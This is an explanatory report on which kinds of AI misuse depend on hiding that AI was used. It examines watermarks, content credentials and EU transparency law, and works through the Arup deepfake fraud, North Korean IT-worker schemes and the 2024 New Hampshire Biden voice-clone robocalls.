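# Which kinds of AI misuse depend on hiding that AI was used

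## The claim that misuse needs hidden AI, and how to test it

AI misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Fraudsters use it to clone voices and faces, propagandists use it to write posts, harassers use it to make sexual images of real people, and hackers use AI agents to break into other people's computers. Governments also worry that someone will ask a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. Lawmakers and AI companies have responded to part of this with *provenance signals*, which are marks, records or notices that indicate to a person or a machine that AI produced or altered something.

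These measures rest on an often unstated assumption, here called the *concealment hypothesis*, that most AI misuse fails once the people affected know AI was involved. If the hypothesis is true, an AI company can block many harms at once by marking everything its models produce, without having to judge what each user is doing. But even a flawless mark on every output would not reduce the kinds of misuse for which the hypothesis is false.

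### Advocates of making AI visible

Each of the best-known advocates relies on some part of the hypothesis, but none states it in quite that form. In *Turing's Red Flag*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2015) proposed a law that would require designers to build autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else, and require the systems to identify themselves at the start of any interaction, even with another machine. The name refers to Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle.

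Walsh gave several reasons, and only some of them concern misuse. An AI might impersonate someone we trust and get us to follow its instructions. People might also cause an accident by assuming that a machine has human abilities it lacks, or they might grow attached to it. The longest example is about road safety. A driver in fog who knows that the car ahead is autonomous can assume that its radar detects a clear road, and so doesn't need to leave a larger gap in case it brakes. Online poker fits the concealment hypothesis much better, because most sites already ban bots and few players would stay at the table with one that identified itself. Walsh was unsure about computer-written text and accepted that it was a grey area.

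The philosopher Daniel Dennett came closer to the full hypothesis in *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (*The Atlantic*, May 2023), whose main passages are reproduced in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*. Dennett wanted to outlaw both making "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass for human, and "passing along" such systems, much as the law treats counterfeit money. He took as his model the EURion constellation, a pattern on banknotes that copying machines recognise. Computer scientists could put similar, nearly indelible patterns into AI output, which would expose fakes if the makers of phones, computers and televisions installed software to interrupt them with a warning. Anyone who disabled the patterns would face "horrific penalties".

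The banknote comparison is flawed because a central bank chooses to print the EURion pattern on genuine notes, while Dennett's pattern would sit on the counterfeit and so depend on the cooperation of whoever supplies the counterfeiter's tools. His proposal is more complete than much of what followed in that it covers delivery, with the warning appearing on the victim's own screen. Dennett also conceded that even if people learn reliable ways to expose counterfeit people, the damage to human trust will be enormous, so that part of the harm would remain despite disclosure.

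Two months later the idea reached government policy. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised "robust technical mechanisms", such as watermarking, to let users know when content is AI-generated. According to the list of commitments reproduced in Silicon UK's *AI Firms Agree Safeguards, Including Watermarks For AI Content*, this "reduces the dangers of fraud and deception". The list makes that claim in one sentence, with no explanation of how a fraudster's target would learn of the watermark. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes the promise as covering audio and visual content, so a scam conducted in writing would have fallen outside it.

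### The harms lawmakers have in mind

Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, collected 49 policy documents from the United States and the European Union, dated from January 2022 to the first days of 2025, and coded them by theme. Forty-three were bills or laws, and seven of those had passed. Twenty of the 43 covered all AI content, and 23 covered particular uses. Elections were by far the most common subject, with 17 bills on political communication and advertising. The documents also mention misinformation, deepfakes and non-consensual intimate images, and people in the wider debate also raise fraud, scams and plagiarism.

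Twenty-six of these bills placed the duty to disclose on the person who uses the AI tool, and fourteen placed it on the company that provides the tool. Placing the duty on users suggests that the drafters had in mind offenders like a registered election campaign, which has good reason to obey. An anonymous forger has no such reason, and the rule only adds a second offence to the first. Fourteen bills called for some form of invisible mark, but only two of them acknowledged that someone would need a way to detect it.

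Ten bills reflected the concealment hypothesis by covering only content that a reasonable person would take for real, so they required no disclosure for openly fake material. Fábrega and colleagues point out that openly fake material, such as pornographic deepfakes, can still do serious harm.

Their broadest criticism is that participants in the policy debate seldom explain how marking would reduce the harms that motivate it, when people have long committed most of those harms without AI. But a harm can be old while one way of committing it is new. People forged letters from the boss long before computers existed, but forging a live video of the boss is a new method, and it may well depend on hiding AI. Each method therefore needs to be examined separately, not judged by the history of fraud in general. One of the non-legislative documents in the collection, a 2024 election briefing from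 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, partly does this. It warned that AI could improve the deceptive emails attackers send to election staff, and recommended multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and other measures that don't involve detecting AI.

### The kinds of provenance signal

In public debate "watermarking" often stands for four different things. They differ in who has to cooperate and in who can read the result.

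A *watermark*, in the strict sense, is a statistical pattern that the model's operator puts into output during generation, which readers cannot see but someone with the key can detect. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) explains the method for Claude, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text technique. A language model writes one word at a time, and at many points several words would do equally well. After "The weather today was cold and", both "overcast" and "grey" are fine, and ordinarily a random number determines the choice. With the watermark on, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it instead. The choices still look random, but someone with the key can check whether they match the ones it would have produced, and the evidence gets stronger as the passage gets longer. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players take their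 moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. Nobody at the table notices a difference, but an observer who knows pi could later work out where the moves came from.

Watermarking needs places where several words would do, and some text has few of them. A short passage gives the detector little evidence. Only one word can correctly follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so the watermark can't affect the choice. Code is often just as constrained, and the watermark tends to survive only where wording is arbitrary, such as in comments. These limits matter for misuse because a scam message may be only two lines long and malicious software is code.

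According to Anthropic, a positive result shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. It does not distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, detect other companies' models, or reveal anything about the user. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to clean up or translate their own drafts could end up with an AI signature on them. This is true of translation, because Claude chooses every word, but light proofreading will often leave too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detected. Plenty of honest text will still carry the mark, which makes it a weaker sign of misuse.

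Access to the detector is also limited. Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists who may apply: regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, civil society groups in the EU, and some businesses with their own legal duties. The company plans to widen access, but for now someone who receives a suspicious message cannot run the check.

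*Content credentials* are cryptographically signed metadata attached to a file. They record how someone made or edited the file and leave the picture or recording itself unchanged. Most follow the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, which camera makers and photo-editing software also use. Anyone with a compatible tool can read the record, and Anthropic offers a free checker for files from Claude. The signature lets a reader confirm who issued the record, which a text watermark cannot do for someone without the key.

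An *AI label* is a notice that people can see or hear, such as a caption under a video or a sentence at the start of a phone call. It requires no detector, but the user, the platform or the maker of the tool has to add it. Some of the bills that Fábrega and colleagues studied specify the label in great detail. One from Pennsylvania would have required it to cover 30 per cent of an image at no less than 50 per cent opacity.

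After-the-fact *detectors* work without anyone's cooperation. Programs such as Pangram look for features common in AI prose, such as certain constructions and the word "quietly". They infer AI use from style, whereas a watermark check tests for a deliberately added pattern. Fábrega and colleagues describe these detectors as prone to false alarms and easy to evade, and note that OpenAI withdrew its own.

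Marks can disappear when people rewrite a text, take a screenshot or convert a file, and some models add none in the first place.

### What European law now requires

In the European Union, the 2023 pledge has become a duty under Article 50 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that the article's transparency obligations apply from 2 August 2026. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, who use them in their work. According to the Commission's outline, carried in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and add machine-readable marks to what the system generates or manipulates. Deployers must tell people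 about deepfakes, AI-generated publications on matters of public interest, and systems that read emotions or sort people by their biometric data.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, gave providers four more months to meet the marking duty in Article 50(2) for systems placed on the market before 2 August (Recital 38). That period ended on 2 December 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) gives the same date and a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which calls for several layers of marking at once and, according to Anthropic, has about 190 signatories. The company says it marks Claude's output worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to confine the marks to Europe.

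The labelling duty for text is narrower than the marking duty. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says it generally applies only to published text that informs the public on certain topics of public interest, and does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A private message to a fraud victim is not that kind of publication, but it would still contain the provider's invisible mark, which anyone with the means to detect it could find.

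The same European Union regulation also amends the Act's list of prohibited practices to cover AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Here lawmakers targeted the making of the content and did not suggest that labelling it would solve the problem.

### Four things an offender may hide

The word "deception" lumps together several kinds of secret, and a provenance signal reveals only one of them.

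An offender may hide the fact that *AI* produced the voice, picture, message or keystrokes. The concealment hypothesis is about this kind of secret, and the poker bot is a clear example.

The offender may hide *the speaker's identity*. Identity deception means lying about who is speaking or acting, whether or not AI is used. It often accompanies hidden AI, as when a cloned voice claims to be a relative in trouble, but a human mimic can tell the same lie, and so can an AI that admits it is an AI. Banks and shops use automated assistants, so a fraudulent AI caller might open with "I am the virtual assistant of your bank". The caller would then be disclosing that it is an AI, as a disclosure law demands, while lying about whom it represents.

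*Purpose concealment* is hiding a harmful aim from the company whose AI or service the offender is using. For example, someone who wants working attack code may pose as a security tester. The AI company does not know the real reason for the request, but it already knows that its own AI is involved, so it would learn nothing new from a watermark.

Finally, *the people behind the operation* may be hidden. A reader may know that a machine wrote a political post without knowing which government or business paid for it. Provenance signals could in principle carry this information, but Anthropic's signal, as described above, does not identify users, and Fábrega and colleagues warn that putting a creator's details into a mark can conflict with privacy.

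A schemer may keep all four secrets at once, and from different people. For example, they may hide the AI from the victim, the purpose from the AI company, and the organisers from the police. The test of whether the scheme depends on hiding AI is to imagine that only the AI is revealed and every other lie stays in place. If the victim would still pay, or the intruder would still get into the computer, the scheme did not depend on hiding AI.

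### A five-step test

That thought experiment assumes a perfect signal. Real ones have a longer way to go, and the test below, which is this report's own and comes from none of the works cited, follows them along it. For a provenance signal to prevent a harm, five things must all happen:

1. A signal exists. The tool that the offender used put a mark, record or label on its output, or a detector can supply a verdict.
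2. It survives the channel, meaning the phone line, messaging app, screenshot or edit between the tool and the target.
3. It reaches someone able to act before the harm occurs. That may be the victim, a bank clerk, or a platform's software.
4. It changes what that person or software does.
5. The offender has no cheap substitute, such as a human voice, a hacked account or a different story. Switching to an AI model that adds no mark counts under the first step.

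An invented case shows how the steps combine. A fraudster sends a company's bookkeeper a voice message in the director's cloned voice, asking for a payment that day. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the voice tool marks its output. If it does, the mark has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the messaging app. If it survives, the chance that some program reads it and alerts the bookkeeper before the money leaves is again 50 per cent. A bookkeeper who gets the alert stops the payment 70 per cent of the time, and in 80 per cent of those cases the fraudster has no other cheap way to get it made. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the chance that all five do is their product:

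0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.084

The signal prevents about one such fraud in twelve. No single step looks hopeless, but all of them must succeed, so improving one has a limited effect. If every voice tool in the world marked its output, the first figure would rise to 1, but the product would rise only to 0.14.

Misuse is *dependent in principle* on hiding AI if it would fail once a perfect provenance signal reached the right person in time. Such a signal guarantees the first three steps, so with the same numbers, 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, or just over half, of the attempts would fail. Misuse is *interruptible in practice* if the signals now deployed would stop it. That depends on all five steps, which lowers the figure to 0.084. Where the gap between the two figures is wide, engineers and regulators could narrow it, for example with more robust marks or with warnings that appear where victims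 will see them. Where even the first figure is close to zero, better watermarks would help little, and the defence has to come from somewhere else.

The fourth step is the hardest to judge by reasoning alone, though experiments on AI labels measure some of it. The estimate for the first step is the least stable, because a fraudster who learns that one voice tool marks its output can switch to one that doesn't. A figure that holds for careless offenders may therefore be far too high for careful ones. The test also counts only prevention, so it leaves out the value of a watermark that helps the police a month after the bookkeeper's money has gone.

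## Faked faces on video calls: the Arup payment and North Korean job applicants

In January 2024 fraudsters used a pre-recorded video conference to take about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) from Arup, a British engineering and design firm. The case is among the best evidence that some kinds of AI misuse depend on hiding that AI was used, because the employee who made the payments had been suspicious until he saw the faked faces.

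### How the fraudsters obtained 15 transfers

The fraudsters first wrote to an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office, posing as the chief financial officer at the head office in Britain, and invited him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. He doubted the request, but according to China Daily (2024) his doubts faded once he saw what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues on the screen.

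Everyone else on the call was fake. Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had made the footage in advance, using video and audio from YouTube of the people they impersonated, and that it involved no dialogue with the victim, Hong Kong Free Press reported. The Secretary for Security repeated this in *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, the Hong Kong government's written answer to a legislator in June 2024. The fake executive gave his instructions and ended the meeting on a pretext, and the fraudsters sent further payment instructions by instant message.

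Within a week the employee had made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) reports that he discovered the fraud by checking with the head office. The police received a report on 29 January.

Some later accounts suggest a live conversation. In its introduction, the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), an interview with Arup's chief information officer, describes the employee as having talked to deepfakes. The officer does not say in the interview that the call was live, but says he later tried to make a real-time deepfake of himself with open-source software, which took about 45 minutes and "wasn't particularly convincing". The police account deserves more weight because it is more specific and rests on an investigation, but it may not cover every contact. According to The Standard's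 *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, the fraudsters also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls with staff in Hong Kong.

Whether the call was live matters because a recording cannot answer questions. If the employee had asked the fake chief financial officer anything unexpected, the fraud would probably have failed, even if the employee had never thought of deepfakes. The fraudsters relied on rank and hurry to prevent such questions. A senior inspector told The Standard that subordinates generally don't interrupt their supervisors, and that scammers often claim to be very busy and leave as soon as they have given instructions.

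Others have used the same method since. In May 2024 an employee of a multinational trading company watched nearly 30 minutes of altered video in which a "fake boss" told the employee to transfer almost HK$4 million. In March 2025 a victim in Singapore joined a Zoom call with a deepfaked chief executive and then sent more than US$499,000 of the company's money to an account the scammers controlled. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore and Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 in a Scam* (2025), he noticed the scam only when they asked for another US$1.4 million.

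### Whether an AI notice would have stopped the payment

In the form it took, the Arup fraud depended in principle on hiding AI. If a perfect notice on the employee's screen had identified everyone else in the meeting as AI-generated, with every other lie left in place, he would very likely have stopped. He had set aside his doubts because of the faces he saw, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a whole group of synthetic colleagues to discuss secret payments. One executive might plausibly blame a broken camera for using an AI avatar, but that excuse would not cover the entire group.

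The provenance signals now in use would probably not have stopped the fraud. A fraudster can choose an open-source program, run it on their own computer and remove the part that adds a mark. Even a marked video would have lost its content credentials, because a video call does not send the file that holds them. The fraudster plays the file into the calling software as if it came from a camera, and the software compresses the pictures into a new stream.

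A watermark in the picture itself could travel further, but it would have to survive heavy compression and shrinking, since each participant in a group call fills only part of the screen. The employee's calling software would then have to look for that particular watermark and warn him during the meeting or soon after. The transfers took several days, so even a late warning could have saved some of the money.

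Without such a signal, the employee had to rely on his own eyes and ears. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) puts people's accuracy at identifying deepfakes at 55 to 60 per cent, when guessing would give about 50. This average is only a rough guide to what happens at work, because people in a recognition test know that some of the faces are fake, whereas an employee in a meeting is usually thinking about the meeting. On the other hand, the employee may know the real person well and notice a wrong phrase or gesture. At Arup, seeing familiar faces made the victim less careful, so he was worse off than if he had learned nothing from the video.

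### Real faces used for the same trick

One group of North Korean state hackers plays real footage in faked meetings, so a perfect AI notice would have been much less use against them. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) describes the scheme, which the FBI calls FaceStealer. The hackers used it to steal more than $400 million in cryptocurrency in 18 months.

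After breaking into someone's computer, the hackers take over that person's account on Telegram, a messaging app, and invite the person's contacts to a video meeting. The link leads to a copy of Zoom or Microsoft Teams that the hackers run themselves. When the target joins, the hackers play webcam footage of the account's real owner, which they secretly recorded during an earlier fake meeting, and often add footage of other victims. They then send a typed message saying that the target's sound has a problem, with a "fix" that installs malicious software. The fake meeting also records the target's webcam, and the hackers can use that footage to deceive the target's contacts.

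The FBI says North Korean hackers who steal cryptocurrency still rely overwhelmingly on genuine recordings in their video calls, though they have begun to make deepfakes, mainly of well-known people in that business. During most of these calls an accurate AI notice would show nothing, because no AI made the faces. The headline of The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026) nevertheless refers to "deepfake video calls".

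The Arup fraudsters could have tried something similar, with silent footage of the real chief financial officer and typed instructions, but it would have been harder. Their public clips were probably of interviews and talks, which don't look like a man at his desk, so they would have needed to steal webcam footage first. AI saved them that work. A notice that revealed the use of AI would therefore stop a fraudster who has only public videos, but not one who has 900 stolen recordings.

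### Calling the executive back

The employee uncovered the Arup fraud by checking with the head office. If he had done so before the first transfer, by calling the chief financial officer on a number from the company's directory, he would almost certainly not have sent the money, and he would not have needed any sign that AI was used. Hong Kong police recommend verifying by phone whenever a relative or friend asks for money in a video or audio recording.

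An employee who calls the executive back can find out whether they really asked for the payment. This works whether the fraudster used a deepfake, stolen footage or a talented mimic, so the fraudster gains nothing by switching methods. But the employee has to use a separate channel. An incoming call proves little, because callers can falsify the displayed number. In the FaceStealer scheme, the hackers control the friend's Telegram account, so a target who writes to it to ask whether the invitation is real will get a reply from them.

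The police also suggest asking the person to turn their head in different directions, and Prakash adds asking them to pick up a pencil or change the lighting. These requests are meant to reveal flaws in a live deepfake, and they will work less well as the software improves. They would still expose any recording, real or synthetic, because the person in it cannot respond. The police also suggest asking questions that only the real person could answer, which test identity directly.

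All these checks depend on a junior employee being willing to make them. The fraudsters who targeted Arup described the transactions as confidential, which makes a phone call to the head office feel like a breach of trust. A company can reduce this problem by making the call compulsory for every large payment to a new account. The employee then doesn't need to be suspicious, or brave enough to question a superior.

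### North Korean workers under false names

The Arup fraudsters had to deceive their victim for about a week, but North Koreans who take remote technology jobs under false identities may have to deceive an employer for months or years. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) estimates that their government, which controls thousands of these workers, receives 85 to 90 per cent of what they earn. The money helps pay for nuclear weapons. Some of the workers also steal data or extort their employers, and a company that pays them may be breaking sanctions law.

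A case that ended in April 2026 shows how much of this kind of fraud works without AI. A US court sentenced two Americans to 108 and 92 months in prison for their part in a scheme that ran from about 2021 to October 2024. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, the group used the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies, and earned over $5 million for North Korea. The employers posted laptops to American homes, known as laptop farms, where helpers attached devices that let the workers control the laptops from abroad. The helpers also set up shell companies to make the workers seem affiliated with legitimate US businesses. One person overseas obtained export-controlled files from a Californian defence contractor.

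The department does not mention the workers using AI. They may have used it, but the scheme began before ChatGPT was released in late 2022, and it depended on stolen names, American addresses and helpers. These are still in demand. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, reports that federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and seized 187 laptops and other devices.

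AI has nevertheless changed how the workers get and keep their jobs. The most detailed evidence is Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), which describes how North Korean operators used Claude.

The operators had Claude invent professional histories and project portfolios, and tailor CVs and cover letters to specific job advertisements. Some apparently wanted to hide that they had used AI. In one of the sample prompts that Anthropic reconstructed, the user asks for a summary of their experience in simple English and tells Claude not to use "AI terms and verbs". But many honest applicants get help from AI with their CVs, so an employer would have little reason to reject someone for that. Lies about the applicant's name, nationality or degree would be more damaging if the employer discovered them.

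AI also helps at this stage by removing language errors that could expose the workers. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which several governments contributed to, advises employers to watch for profiles with signs of bad machine translation, but says the workers may use language models to write convincing ones.

Hiding the AI matters most in the interview, because most interviews would end if the interviewer knew the candidate's face was synthetic. A worker who has stolen an American's identity may need to look like the photograph on the documents, and face-swapping software can create that likeness. Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams* (2025) reported that people had recorded suspected North Korean personas using real-time deepfake video in interviews. The practice has continued. *North Korean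 Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) described a cell, infiltrated by the security firm Nisos, that used AI in its interviews.

Anthropic also found that operators used Claude for live help during coding tests. A notice that AI was used would matter to an employer who forbids it in the test, and much less to one who allows it.

Instead of faking a face, the workers can pay someone else to appear on camera. In October 2026 the FBI reported that they were hiring Americans to do this, attend interviews, pass identity checks, and supply urine samples and fingerprints. They also pay freelancers from South Asia and West Africa to sit interviews for them. One reason, according to the FBI, is that companies have become better at detecting the workers. Better detection of synthetic faces may therefore lead more of them to use stand-ins. Detection would still help, because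 stand-ins cost money and each one is another person who might talk to the police.

Most of the activity that Anthropic saw was daily work, and about 80 per cent was consistent with a job the operator already held. Building the parts of websites and apps that users see accounted for 61 per cent of the activity, general programming for 26 per cent, interview preparation for 10 per cent and server-side programming for 3 per cent. The operators also asked for help with office life. In two of the reconstructed prompts, the user asks about the meaning of the symbol "^_^" and of a message about the season's first picnic.

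Anthropic concluded that these people could not write basic code or communicate professionally without Claude, and that each could probably now hold several jobs at once. But the governments that issued the July 2026 alert wrote that North Korean IT workers often have high-level skills. Both descriptions may be accurate, because Anthropic studied people who used Claude, and those who needed the most help would have left the most traces. Anthropic's percentages also count only activity on Claude, so they leave out any face-swapping done with other software.

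Even if Anthropic is right about how much these workers need AI, they may not need to hide that they use it. Many of them might lose their jobs within weeks without Claude, but many employers accept AI-assisted programming and some encourage it, so a notice that AI had written part of the code would often change nothing. An employer might well dismiss someone who could do nothing without Claude, but a provenance signal would show only that AI was involved, as it would for any colleague who used it. It would not show how much the worker depended on AI, or that the worker was in North Korea.

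The measures that do reveal this check identity and location. The FBI recommends "identity in depth", which means combining many weak signs throughout a person's employment, such as remote-control software on a company laptop and frequent changes of bank account or address. It also recommends live verification and several forms of identification, and an earlier notice (FBI, 2025) advised employers to do as much of the hiring as possible in person. Anthropic banned the operators' accounts and improved its tools for recognising such users from information that other organisations share.

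### Detectors inside the calling software

Detectors built into calling software might solve the problem of lost marks, because they would check the incoming picture and sound for traces of synthesis.

Detectors built into call software could help most in job interviews, because the employer hosts the call and can choose the software. Victims of payment fraud often can't choose it. At Arup, the fraudsters sent the invitation. In the FaceStealer scheme, the hackers built the meeting program, so a detector inside the real Zoom would never run. A detector on the target's own computer could avoid that problem by checking whatever appeared on the screen, but it still wouldn't catch fraudsters who used genuine footage.

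Accuracy is the other difficulty. The World Economic Forum wrote in 2025 that detection "consistently" lags behind the generation of deepfakes, though this was a broad judgement and didn't measure any product on live calls. Even a good detector could raise mostly false alarms, because very few calls are fake. Hong Kong police began counting deepfake frauds separately in 2023 and had received only three cases by the end of May 2024. Many more may have gone unreported, as Arup's chief information officer suspects, but they would still be a tiny fraction of calls in the city.

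Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of fake calls and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine ones, and that one call in 10,000 is fake. In 10,000 calls, it would raise about 100 false alarms and usually catch the one fake. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. The FBI similarly warns that aggressive controls in hiring could exclude qualified applicants and harm legitimate employees.

A company could raise the share of alarms that are correct by running the detector only on calls in which someone asks for money. If one in 100 of those calls were fake, about half of the alarms would be correct. An alarm would then be enough reason to phone the executive before paying, although a company that already required the call-back would not need the alarm.

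## A cloned presidential voice: the New Hampshire robocalls of 2024

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters received a recorded phone call in which an AI clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote on Tuesday. US phone companies attach a signed record to calls to show whether the displayed number is genuine, a technical safeguard that the Arup employee did not have. Almost 4,000 of the calls wrongly carried the highest level of assurance available.

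### How Steve Kramer made the calls

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, reconstructed what he did from emails, payment records and an interview with him. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script and sent it on the Saturday morning to an acquaintance, a street magician from New Orleans who knew AI software. The magician made the recording with a tool from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs and returned two versions the same day. Kramer's father paid $150 for the recording on his son's behalf.

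The script was about 90 words long and included "What a bunch of malarkey", a favourite phrase of Biden's. It also included the line "It's important that you save your vote for the November election", although people who vote in a primary can still vote in November. The recording never mentioned Biden's name, so the impersonation depended on listeners recognising the voice.

Kramer searched campaign finance filings for a number to display as the caller ID. He chose the mobile number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was treasurer of a group urging people to write Biden's name on the ballot. He told investigators that people in New Hampshire are more likely to answer a local number. A calling company, Voice Broadcasting, then dialled 9,581 numbers in about an hour, using equipment from a related company, Life Corporation.

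The number's real owner began to get puzzled calls within minutes, and had received eleven by eight o'clock. One woman said she had received a call from President Biden and wanted to be taken off the list, so she seems to have believed the message. The owner spent that evening and the next day correcting the message for as many people as possible. On Monday the White House confirmed that the recording was fake, and news outlets covered the story widely. So the truth was public before the polls opened, though it can't have reached everyone who had heard the recording.

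### A signed record that misled the phone companies

US phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to authenticate caller ID. The company that first puts a call onto the network records how much it knows about the caller and the displayed number, and signs the record cryptographically. The record travels with the call. The company at the other end checks the signature and uses the record, along with other information, to decide whether to block the call or flag it as suspicious. Only companies with a certificate from an approved issuer can sign.

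The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) sets out three levels of assurance, called attestations:

- **A (full):** the signing company put the call onto the network, can identify its customer, and has verified the customer's link to the displayed number.
- **B (partial):** the company put the call onto the network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the link to the number.
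- **C (gateway):** the company has no relationship with the caller, as when a call arrives from abroad.

Lingo Telecom, a carrier for Life Corporation, put 3,978 of the robocalls onto the network and signed all of them at level A. Shortly before the FCC issued its notice, Lingo raised its count to 13,235, more than the total Life had reported. The FCC had no time to check the new figure.

In February 2024 Lingo blamed a switch that had signed the calls "inadvertently", but in March it said that it had verified the number through its contract with Life. Its evidence was a one-page form from July 2021, on which Life had ticked a box to certify that it would identify its own customers and that it had a verified link to the numbers they used. Lingo had checked nothing about the number Kramer chose. It knew who Life was but not whether Life could use the number, so level B would have been accurate.

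The FCC concluded that the false A-level attestation made the receiving companies less likely to block or flag the calls. A correct B-level attestation might still not have stopped the calls, since the companies would also have considered other factors.

STIR/SHAKEN concerns phone numbers, not AI, so it isn't strictly a provenance signal, but it closely resembles content credentials, which are also signed records. It passed the early steps of the five-step test because the record existed, survived transmission and reached software that could act before anyone picked up the phone. However, the record made that software more likely to treat the calls as legitimate. The signature proved that Lingo had vouched for the number, but not that Lingo had grounds to. Content credentials would have the same problem if someone signed a false statement about how a photograph was made.

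Even a correct level A signature would have given no information about the voice. If Kramer had displayed a number that belonged to him, Lingo could properly have signed the calls at level A, even though the president's voice was fake.

### Hidden AI or a false claim to speak for Biden

Most voters who learned only that the voice was AI would probably have ignored the call, because in early 2024 few people expected a president to call them using a cloned voice. The calls as Kramer made them therefore depended in principle on hiding AI, though less than the Arup fraud did, where a whole meeting of synthetic colleagues would have been hard to explain. Kramer could have opened with something like "This is an AI version of President Biden's voice, used with his permission." Some voters would have believed it, especially since the number on their screens belonged to a Biden supporter.

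That excuse is becoming more plausible. *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (Javaid, 2026) describes campaigns that text voters through bots taught to sound like the candidate. Those bots only send text, but a candidate could approve a voice clone for the same purpose, for instance to address voters in a language the candidate doesn't speak. An AI notice on such a call would be true and harmless, but it wouldn't show whether the candidate had agreed to the call. The more campaigns use authorised clones, the less reason voters will have to treat an AI notice as a warning.

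If the AI had instead stayed hidden but voters had learned that the call came from Steve Kramer, a consultant they had never heard of, the message would have carried little weight. One FCC commissioner made this point in a statement issued with the agency's notice, asking who would listen to him. Kramer needed the message to carry the president's authority, and cloning the president's voice was a cheap way to do that.

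New Hampshire law already required prerecorded political messages to identify both their sender and whoever paid for them, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), but Kramer's recording identified neither.

Nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of the calls. The three voters who later sued Kramer all realised that the caller wasn't Biden, and all of them voted. They may not be typical of the people who were called, since someone who spots a fake is more likely to sue over it. The FCC did not have to determine whether the calls kept anyone from voting, because the caller ID law requires proof that the caller intended to deceive, not that anyone believed him.

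### What an impressionist could have done

A human impressionist could have done nearly the same job. The message was short, and nobody who answered could ask it a question. One good recording would have been enough, because the dialling equipment, not the AI, placed the thousands of calls. Phone lines also carry a narrow range of sound, which helps hide flaws in an imitation.

AI made the work cheaper and quicker, and it meant Kramer didn't have to find a performer willing to speak those words. But he still had an accomplice who could expose him, the magician, who went public on 23 February. Kramer admitted his role three days later.

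If Kramer had used an impressionist, a flawless AI detector would have found nothing, but the laws he broke would still have applied. The FCC fined him for displaying a false phone number, an offence that does not depend on what the caller says or how he made the recording. The federal rule on consent covers any "artificial or prerecorded voice", including a recorded human one, and New Hampshire's rule about naming the sender would also cover an impressionist's recording.

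An offender who wants to imitate a famous politician, then, can cheaply hire an impressionist instead of using AI. That option isn't available for people no impressionist has studied. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) describes scammers who cloned a sheriff's voice to impersonate him. A scammer would have trouble finding an impressionist who already did his voice, whereas cloning software needs only recordings.

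A Mexican case from October 2026 involves more powerful people. AFP's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026) reported the arrest of a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán, his wife, his children and a bodyguard. The authorities accuse him of extorting judges, governors and employees of the presidency by cloning their voices, and say the scheme brought in "substantial amounts of money". If the charges are true, a small group imitated many officials, which would have been difficult without AI. A perfect AI notice would probably have made these calls fail, since an official with a genuine demand has little reason to make it through a clone. Calling the official back on a known number would also have exposed the deception.

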